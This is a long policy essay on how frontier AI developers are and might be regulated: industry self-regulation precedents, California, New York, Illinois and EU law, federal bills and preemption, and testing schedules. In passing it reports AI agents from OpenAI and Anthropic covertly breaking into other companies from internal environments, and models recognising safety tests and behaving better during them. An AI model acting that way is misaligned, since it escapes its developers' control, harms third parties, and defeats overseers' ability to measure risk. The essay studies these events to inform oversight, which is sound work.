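The study has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more fully than others, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. It also measured routine pollution, so we cannot tell from it whether members had fewer serious accidents, which would be the closer comparison with AI. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry later replaced the original codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. These changes came about 13 years after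 the programme's launch.

### The nuclear industry tries it with a regulator

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nuclear operators realised that the public would blame all of them for one operator's mistakes, and that December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described how INPO worked and considered it as a model for the oil industry.

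INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years. A team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff of other operators who joined for that inspection only. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant. Once a year INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 operators and showed them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. A 5 triggered a shutdown, but no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

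Operators faced financial and regulatory consequences as well as embarrassment. According to Trout, they had to belong to INPO to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, and INPO's inspections affected their premiums. INPO also told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, about serious problems at particular plants. By the time King and Lenox wrote, it had twice given the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown order. Trout adds that INPO leaked damaging information to the regulator about one plant owner, which led to the dismissal of the owner's chief executive and chief operating officer.

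*Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by Rees based on well over a hundred interviews, is the best-known account of INPO. Rees considers INPO a surprising success. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the chemical study, because INPO inspected every commercial plant, leaving none for comparison. The accident also led to a regulatory backlash, whose effects are hard to separate from INPO's. Still, the case shows that competitors' employees can carry out serious inspections that their own industry pays for.

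The Deepwater Horizon commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it. It cited as one example of failure a voluntary programme that the Securities and Exchange Commission began in 2004, which left the largest investment banks to assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended the programme four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the housing market, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

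### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

These cases suggest that self-regulation works best when an industry has few firms, a shared reputation, real inspections by peers or other informed outsiders, and a government that can step in. King reaches similar conclusions in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* and adds that successful programmes have a forum where members can revise the rules. In late 2026, frontier AI meets the condition on the number of firms fairly well, the one on reputation partly, and those on inspections and government intervention poorly.

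Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, well below the 26 nuclear operators. But the American nuclear operators all answered to one regulator, while frontier AI developers include Chinese and French companies that an industry body based in Washington could not easily discipline. Nuclear operators also competed less with one another, which King and Lenox list among the reasons INPO may have worked. AI companies compete for the same customers and engineers.

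Adding companies raises the danger even if all of them mean well. Trout points to the "unilateralist's curse", in which several people can each take a risky step alone, so one person's misjudgment is enough for it to happen. Suppose each company has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and their errors are independent. With five companies, the chance that at least one releases such a model is about 23%. With ten, it is about 40%. Sharing test results would lower these chances, which is one reason to cooperate even if no company wants to cheat.

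AI companies share a reputation to some extent. Several of the bills now in Congress followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and they would restrict OpenAI's rivals as well as OpenAI. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on a whole industry. This gives every company a reason to want good rules, but also a temptation to let the others bear the expense. A shared reputation can also encourage public relations more than safety. Unlike a fishing community, which runs out of fish if it overfishes, an industry worried about its image can hire lobbyists instead of making its products safer.

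Nothing in AI resembles INPO's inspections yet. Trout saw the beginnings of a body like INPO in the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, but thought it had a very long way to go. METR's access to Anthropic is a real advance since then, and OpenAI's agreements with four research groups are a smaller one. But each company made its own arrangements, and no single body grades all the companies or reports to a regulator. Peer inspection would be harder than in nuclear power, because a Google engineer who spent two weeks examining OpenAI's training methods would learn things that Google could use. Competition law may also restrict how far rivals can punish one another.

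The lack of a trusted certifier weakens technical checks as well. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines ways of governing AI models in use and rates how useful each would be under four kinds of regulation. Self-regulation rates lowest and is the only kind that would block any of the methods outright. It would block three, because each needs an independent party to vouch for the result. Its one advantage is in monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The low rating is partly a matter of definition, since the paper does not count an industry that sets up accredited laboratories or independent auditors as self-regulation.

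Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the chemical industry study on AI companies. King and Lenox could do it because federal law made factories report their emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. There is no comparable public record of how often AI companies' safeguards fail, so a future AI programme could achieve as little as Responsible Care did and nobody would be able to show it.

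American AI companies face some threat of state action, but much less than nuclear operators do. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* emphasises that nuclear and oil companies cannot operate without government permission. An AI company in the United States needs no permission to train or release a model. California can penalise large developers for breaking their own frameworks, and a Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models, but another federal draft would bar states from regulating AI development for three years. Trout cites research arguing that self-regulation in nuclear power depends on a constant threat of stricter rules. If that is right, a federal law that removed state rules without replacing them would also weaken the AI industry's self-regulation.

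### The case for voluntary rules

The best argument for voluntary rules is that companies know more than regulators about how their models work and fail. A government writing detailed test procedures would need help from the companies' engineers, whose salaries it could rarely match. For this reason, *From Principles to Rules* (2024) would have companies develop the safety practices while regulators draw on their expertise. But it also calls for close oversight, because a developer does not bear all the harm it might cause. Knowing how to test a model is a good reason to let a company design the test, but not to let it decide alone whether the result is good enough. The companies' knowledge is also limited, and Askell and colleagues warn that a company too confident in its system may unintentionally neglect precautions.

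Companies can also change their rules much faster than a legislature can. If researchers discover in March that models can recognise a standard safety test and behave better during it, a company could replace the test in April. A legislature might take years to make the same change. But a company can weaken a rule just as quickly, and Responsible Care shows that voluntary programmes can be slow where change is unwelcome. A law can keep most of the flexibility by requiring companies to meet a general standard and letting them, or an expert agency, update the methods.

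Another advantage of self-regulation is that it can apply across borders. Askell and colleagues observed that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so strict national rules might push them towards countries with lax ones. Voluntary commitments can cover companies in several countries at once, as the Seoul commitments did in 2024. But no authority could make Z.ai publish the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. National laws may also have more influence abroad than this argument implies, if a country applies them to every company that wants to sell there.

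Finally, early law may lock in bad methods, because a company that must pass an official test has less reason to invent a better one. Poor regulation can even increase danger. This is a strong argument against a law that specifies which biology questions a model must fail to answer, but a much weaker one against a law that requires companies to report accidents, admit inspectors and keep their commitments, since those duties remain useful when the tests change.

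Voluntary rules can prepare the way for law. Anderljung and colleagues expected self-regulation to be insufficient alone but thought it could build the infrastructure that formal regulation would need. Voluntary rules can also become a reason to delay regulation. The Deepwater Horizon commission recounts that after political opposition blocked regulation of toxic coal ash, electric utilities adopted a voluntary plan for managing it, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

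## What do laws now require of frontier AI developers, and what would the pending proposals add?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. None of these laws specifies how safe a model has to be. The European Union's AI Act goes somewhat further by requiring developers to assess and reduce the most serious risks, whatever they have promised in their own documents. Most proposals now before American lawmakers would have someone outside the company judge whether its precautions are good enough. None had become law by early December 2026, and politicians were still arguing over whether a national law should replace the state ones.

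### How a company's own rules become binding

The central requirement of *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) is that a large frontier developer "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must cover thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, the risks of using models internally and five other subjects.

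Other duties make the framework harder to ignore. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must not mislead the public about whether it is following the framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes, but must keep the full text for five years. The attorney general can sue for a penalty if the company breaks its own framework.

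If the state set the threshold, two companies with equally capable models would face the same rule. For example, California could require certain safeguards before any developer releases a model that scores above 50 on a standard virus test. Under SB 53, the two companies may face different rules, because one may have set its threshold at 40 and the other at 90.

The design also rewards vague drafting. If a framework forbids releasing a model that answers more than 40 test questions correctly, the company risks a penalty for releasing one that answers 41. A promise of "appropriate safeguards where testing indicates elevated risk" is almost impossible to break, so a company's lawyer has good reason to take the numbers out before publication. SB 53 also does not stop a company from raising its threshold just before a release. It allows 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for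 it, so the explanation could come four weeks after the model. The company would still have to summarise the test results at release, so an attentive reader might notice that they exceed the published threshold.

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that California's SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's own suspicions. ARI also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

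Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the design as a way to produce evidence for later rules. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify what they claim. This approach, "trust but verify", first appeared in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had commissioned. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues do not think SB 53 should be the last word, and they count the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law. (One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the group behind the 2025 report and has since joined Anthropic.)

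AEI likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three state laws.

This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it depends on the disclosures being specific. If one company publishes test scores and another publishes only general reassurances, a legislature can learn little from comparing them. SB 53's first year also gives some reason to doubt the argument. The incidents that led California to propose stricter rules in autumn 2026 were break-ins by AI agents. SB 53 probably did not require the developers to report most of them, because it generally treats a loss of control as reportable only if someone dies or is hurt. The most useful evidence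 so far therefore seems to have come from outside the law's reporting system.

### The four laws compared

| Law | Who is covered | Core duties | Start date | Responsible authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model; report critical incidents; protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces |
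| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model; report critical incidents; register with the state | 1 January 2027 | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | Similar to California's, plus a yearly outside audit | Start of 2027 | Illinois state authorities, with outside auditors checking compliance |
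| EU AI Act, with the safety chapter of its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | Evaluate models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep models secure | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | AI Office of the European Commission |

The state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), so a company cannot avoid them by moving its headquarters. New York's law exempts some academic research but covers companies based elsewhere if their models operate in the state.

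New York also gives a public office more to do. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with DIGIT and renew it at least every two years, according to National Law Review (2026). They must also pay assessments to the state. A new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers (2026). This partly answers ARI's objection, since someone will have the job of reading the frameworks. Even without the power to change a framework, an official reviewer could embarrass a company by pointing out that its framework is too vague to violate.

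The Illinois law mainly adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, after the state's House passed it unanimously. OpenAI supported the law and, on the day of the House vote, published its own governance framework, designed to fit all three state laws. Mondaq describes the three laws together as in effect a national standard. That seems right for companies the size of OpenAI, which can hardly run separate safety programmes for users in Chicago and Dallas.

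Article 55 of the EU's AI Act directly requires a provider to evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to meet those duties. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to write a framework much like the one California requires and to give it to the AI Office, along with a report on each model. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies.

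A European regulator can therefore ask whether a company's precautions are sufficient, whereas a Californian one can mainly ask whether the company did what it promised. But outside researchers will probably learn more from California's law, because under the European code companies send the full documents to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

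### Which developers do the thresholds miss?

A law for frontier developers has to define which developers it covers. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) says that a definition that is too broad burdens fairly harmless models, while one that is too narrow misses dangerous ones. Legislators have used or proposed definitions based on computing power, revenue and research spending.

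Computing power misses models that an efficient developer trains cheaply. OpenAI's o1-mini was one such case, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is another. Engineers estimate the operations used in training by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

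6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The training compute for DeepSeek's V3 was about a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. Yet R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several math and coding tests.

A fixed threshold will also cover more models as computing gets cheaper. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models currently exceed 10^26 operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will presumably be well behind the frontier. The revenue test will exempt smaller developers from the heavier duties, but a large company could have to write risk assessments for models that nobody considers dangerous any more.

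A revenue threshold leaves out companies that spend heavily but sell nothing. Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said they would release no product until they had built superintelligence. A company that kept to such a plan could train an enormous model without any sales, and SB 53 would not require it to write a framework. It would not have to publish a report on the model either, because that duty begins only when a developer makes a model available to others. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the public might not know that the model existed.

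A threshold based on research spending would cover a company like that, but it could miss one that spends less. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about 5.6 million dollars. That figure excludes earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases, so the company's total spending was much higher. Still, a skilled team that builds on other people's published work could stay well below a threshold of a billion dollars a year.

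Which companies a law covers depends on how it combines its tests as well as on the numbers it sets. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 combines a test of model size with two financial tests, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would cover a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. Because meeting either financial test is enough, such a company could be covered even if it had no customers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, reserves its heaviest duties for companies with both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, so a company with no customers would escape those duties however much it spent.

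Defining frontier models by what they can do would be more direct. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) accepts the computing power used in training as a workable proxy but wants definitions to focus more on capabilities. But a developer learns what a model can do only after training and testing it, and some of the duties should apply before then. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. All three criteria favour computing power and revenue. A sensible compromise would use computing power to decide which developers must test their models, then impose further duties based on the results.

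### The stricter bill that California rejected

SB 53 replaced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which both houses of California's legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required large developers to test their models rigorously for safety, reduce the dangers they found, and have a means of shutting the models down. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Critics quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) said that, without a way to update it, the threshold might cover routine AI development while missing smaller models trained by more efficient methods.

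Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, and that small models could be "equally or even more dangerous", as the Kiowa County Press reports. The second objection is a reasonable criticism of any compute threshold, but SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The bigger change was that SB 53 requires companies above the threshold to disclose their precautions, whereas SB 1047 would have required those precautions to be adequate.

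The working group that Newsom set up after the veto helped make that change possible. Its leaders were Cuéllar, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. They took comments from more than 60 experts and warned in their June 2025 report that the chance to set effective rules might not last indefinitely. The Carnegie Endowment found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the fight over SB 1047.

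Newsom has since returned to some of the ideas he had rejected. On 18 September 2026, after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, he ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including ways to require a "kill switch" (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He gave them until 16 November.

### California's plan for standards set by the state

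The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes moving California from the third rung of the ladder to the fourth. According to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. SB 53 also covers some work before release, but it lets companies decide what to do at each stage.

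The state would set standards, and licensed private bodies would turn them into testing procedures, assess the companies continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026), which cites Anadolu Agency. In the virus example, the state might require that a model give no meaningful help to someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. A licensed body, instead of the developer, would then choose the 100 problems and decide what score counts as meaningful help.

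CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further recommendations. The state would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It might also assign evaluators to companies instead of letting companies hire them. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could cap the use of AI to design its successors.

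The cap would probably be the hardest part to define, because it raises Lorica's question of when an engineer's coding agent counts as AI improving itself. A limit on computing power is easier to check than a ban on an activity, but companies would have an incentive to classify their experiments so that they don't count toward the limit.

State standards would make it harder for a company to protect itself with a vague framework, but the standards might also be vague. A rule that requires "reasonable" testing is as vague as a carelessly written framework, and evaluators still disagree about what makes a good test. The plan's advantage is that a public authority could tighten a weak standard for every company at once. The authority's mistakes would also affect every company, which is the main reason to have several licensed bodies develop the tests.

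The report's recommendations will not bind anyone unless the legislature approves them, and California cannot currently order the kind of emergency shutdown the report describes. Legislators return on 7 December 2026. Wiblin, a podcast host who is campaigning for the plan, writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through, that the speaker of the Assembly calls AI safety rules a top priority, and that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both houses. Some new law is therefore fairly likely, although companies will have many chances to weaken it before it passes.

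### The proposals in Washington

The federal measure most directly concerned with new models is voluntary. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It asks developers to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before wider release, according to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026). An earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days, but the White House shelved it after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The order sets no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as frontier models.

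Several proposals would create binding duties:

| Proposal | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal duties for large frontier developers | Discussion draft, released 4 June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Yearly audits, and licensed private bodies to judge the largest developers' frameworks | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Review by the Energy Department before release | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
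| Senate draft of September 2026 | A duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models | Draft |
| Anthropic's bill | Regular reviews by registered outside evaluators | Private draft, shared with members of Congress |
| OpenAI's framework | State rules turned into federal law, and a stronger federal testing centre | Company proposal |

The first two proposals come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is 269 pages long and borrows heavily from the three state laws (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The FRONTIER Act goes further. It would require large developers to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether they had followed it. For the very largest developers, a licensed body would also judge whether following the framework as written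 would keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

The state laws do not include this second judgement. A developer that set its virus threshold at 90 could pass an audit every year because it never released a model that broke its own rule. The licensed body could still find that 90 was far too high. Under the bill, the Department of Commerce would supervise these private bodies, including their choices about what is acceptable, through a new under secretary.

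Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece, warns that a shortage of licensed assessors would delay new companies as effectively as a ban. Because of this risk, the bill requires a yearly federal study of the assessor market. Its top tier also covers only companies that could easily withstand a delay. The risk would grow if Congress later extended the requirement to smaller firms.

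Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants the government to review the most advanced models and considers outside audits insufficient. So do the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who wrote the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) attacks their bill for allowing the Energy Department to nationalise a technology it considers too dangerous. Reason is a libertarian magazine and hostile to the bill, but the bill would give officials far more power than the FRONTIER Act would. Government reviewers can see classified information about weapons and have no customers to please. But the government would have to compete with AI companies for the same few experts.

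Like the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's bill would rely on outside evaluators, who would register with the Department of Commerce. Developers would also have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents. The government could stop a model only in extreme cases and with a judge's approval. On 5 November, the law firm Baker Botts described the bill as an early draft competing with several others.

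OpenAI wants Congress to write the rules of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the state versions, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI would also strengthen the federal centre that evaluates frontier models. On 9 September the company published "The AI Policy Window Is Open. We Need to Act.", an essay calling for mandatory national rules, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026). The newsletter regards such appeals as an attempt to shut out competitors. That suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the rules would be good, because a company can benefit from a law that the public also needs.

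### Should a national law replace the state laws?

The US Constitution lets Congress override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. Supporters of preemption usually want something close to a ceiling. They argue that a company should not need 50 legal opinions to release one product, and that conflicting rules would slow American companies in their competition with China.

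This problem is smaller than the number of state bills suggests. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, cited 1,200 state bills as evidence of "50 states going in 50 different directions". Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* cites a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, which found that 136 of 1,136 state AI bills became law in 2025 and that only 26 of those regulated the private use or development of AI. Many of the other enacted laws created task forces or funded research. Three state laws address frontier safety, and all use the same compute threshold.

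The cost of differing rules also depends on how they differ. A company that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, so it can follow the stricter rule everywhere. Extra forms, registrations and audits cost money, but the companies that owe the heavier duties each earn more than 500 million dollars a year. Conflicting rules would be expensive, for example if one state required a company to publish test results that another required it to keep secret, but no such conflict appears among the three laws.

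All three states let developers meet certain state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In California this applies to incident reporting, and a developer that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it also breaks state law. California's SB 53 also overrides any city or county law passed since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which makes the rules more uniform within the state.

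A national law could replace stronger state rules with weaker ones. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would bar states from regulating AI development for three years and create federal duties in exchange. If California adopted its November plan in 2027 and Congress then passed the draft unchanged, California would probably lose its standards for training and testing. The federal replacement would rest largely on the framework model that California had just judged insufficient.

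Two software trade associations support the draft, while Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO trade union federation have criticised its limits on the states. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The three-year limit is the best feature of the preemption clause, because Congress would have to decide again after seeing how the federal rules had worked. However, three years is a long time in AI, and a state that stopped developing its own expertise could not easily resume.

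A federal floor would avoid most of this danger. Every developer would face the same minimum requirements, and states could still require audits or faster reports. Companies would not have the certainty of a single set of rules, which is why many of them prefer a ceiling that states could not exceed. A ceiling is easier to justify if the national law is at least as strict as the strictest state law and an agency can update it quickly. No current proposal clearly meets both conditions.

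Earlier attempts at preemption failed. In summer 2025 the Senate rejected one by 99 to 1, and supporters later withdrew another from the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws, but Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) notes that it had not displaced the states' frontier rules. Only Congress can pass a law that overrides them.

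The midterm elections of November 2026 made that less likely. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) lists 256 House seats to 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few seats missing. The law firm expects more hearings, document requests and questions about how companies test models before release. Wiblin reports, based on conversations in Washington, that preemption is "basically off the table" before the new Congress meets in January. Any bill not passed by then must be reintroduced.

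The new Democratic majorities are too small to pass a strict federal law over Trump's veto, which would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would need about 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. Republicans would need Democratic votes to pass a weak law that overrides state laws. Unless the parties agree on a compromise such as the FRONTIER Act, state laws will probably remain the main binding rules for frontier developers in the United States. Wiblin thinks a court challenge now threatens California's rules more than Congress does.

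## What should a developer have to test, and at which points?

A developer should have to test a new model for dangerous capabilities before its own staff start using it widely, and again before release. Testing only at release is too late to prevent accidents like the break-ins of 2026, which began while the companies were still developing the models. Current laws require developers to describe their tests and publish the results, but let them choose almost everything about the method. The tests are also becoming less reliable as models improve. Some people therefore want developers to have to prove that a model is safe, instead of going ahead until a test finds a danger.

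### One evaluation from start to finish

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms, Fable and Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it. Before the release, Anthropic tested whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

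A test like this begins with a definition of the harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version of the model describes the two levels the company uses. (Anthropic calls its model cards system cards.) A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic already treated the previous version as CB-1, so the remaining question was whether the new version had reached CB-2.

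Testers can't ask people to develop a real weapon, so they choose a harmless task that needs similar skills. One of Anthropic's scenarios involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, not people, and another involved rare earths. In each, 16 participants used the model to write reports, which graders scored.

The testers then have to get the best performance they can out of the model, which researchers call elicitation. A criminal group might spend months finding good prompts and building tools, so a quick test would underestimate the danger. Testers usually switch off the safeguards too, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model is able to answer.

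Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the other scenario. Graders thought that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often cited papers that had little to do with the problem, and it described its ideas as newer than they were.

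Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2 and released it. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision. The feasibility scores are the best evidence for it, because a plan that experts consider unworkable is of limited use. The figures on time saved are weaker evidence because they are the opinions of participants and graders. Giving the same task to similar people without the model would have measured the time saved directly.

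Mowshowitz complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what result would have changed its decision. This matters more as the model gets closer to the line. In June 2026 Anthropic called its CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and in September it said it held the same view with some uncertainty. By November the estimated time saved had nearly doubled from one model to the next. A company that has not set a threshold in advance can always conclude that the latest score is not quite high enough.

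A numerical threshold could be simple. For example, Anthropic could have announced that it would treat a model as CB-2 if two independent graders gave any report 6 out of 10 for feasibility. Experts would disagree about the number, and it might turn out to be wrong, but they could debate it before the company had a finished product to sell.

### When should the tests take place?

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* names four kinds of catastrophic risk that rules should address: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. Some of these risks begin before release, because a model can escape control or speed up research while it is still inside the company. Members of the public cannot misuse it for biological weapons until the company gives them access.

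| When the test takes place | What it can catch | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Weak security or missing safeguards, before the company spends its computing budget | Any surprise in the finished model, which does not exist yet |
| During training | Dangerous skills or habits that appear early | Whatever later training adds |
| Before internal deployment | Danger from a model that has access to the company's code and computers | Tricks that millions of outside users will try |
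| Before release | Ways around the safeguards in the finished product | Harm that the model has already done inside the company |
| After a major update | New dangers from added tools, weaker filters or better prompting | Harm that occurred before the update |

Developers already accept much of this in principle. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three company policies and found that they typically provided for tests during training and both before and after deployment. The policies also set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient.

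A rule that required testing only at release would have missed the most serious incidents of 2026. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies from internal environments that their developers had thought secure. Under such a rule, neither company would have had to report any test results by then. The rule would also never apply to a company that kept its best model for its own use.

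The version a company releases may also be weaker than the one its staff have been using. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic gave METR an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2. According to Mowshowitz, that version was better at AI research than the one customers later received, and Anthropic was also using a newer model. Tests on the released version would have understated what AI could do inside the company.

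The main argument against earlier tests is cost. A training run produces many intermediate versions, and no company could assign 32 specialists to each. Automated tests are cheap enough to run often during training, and a poor result can trigger a fuller examination. Full testing makes most sense before internal deployment, because that is when the model first gets access to valuable code and can affect the company's other work. The tests before release could then focus on the safeguards and anything that had changed.

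Testing earlier does not help if the test itself causes the accident, as it did at Hugging Face. A developer required to test for hacking should therefore also be required to contain the test.

Anthropic has voluntarily moved some of its checks earlier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's behaviour. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if progress was unsatisfactory, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that Anthropic also postponed the internal deployment of a frontier model. These delays are significant because competing American companies are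 rarely more than a few months apart. However, Anthropic chose the checks itself and will decide whether the model has passed.

### What the laws say about testing

SB 53 lets developers choose their tests and thresholds, but a large developer must review its assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The law does not define extensive use, so one developer might call a week-long trial by 50 engineers a pilot, while another might call it deployment.

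New York's RAISE Act also lets the company choose its testing method. Under the more demanding European Code of Practice, signatories agree to run lighter tests at set points during development and a full assessment before the model goes on the market. But the company still proposes when to test and what level of risk it considers acceptable.

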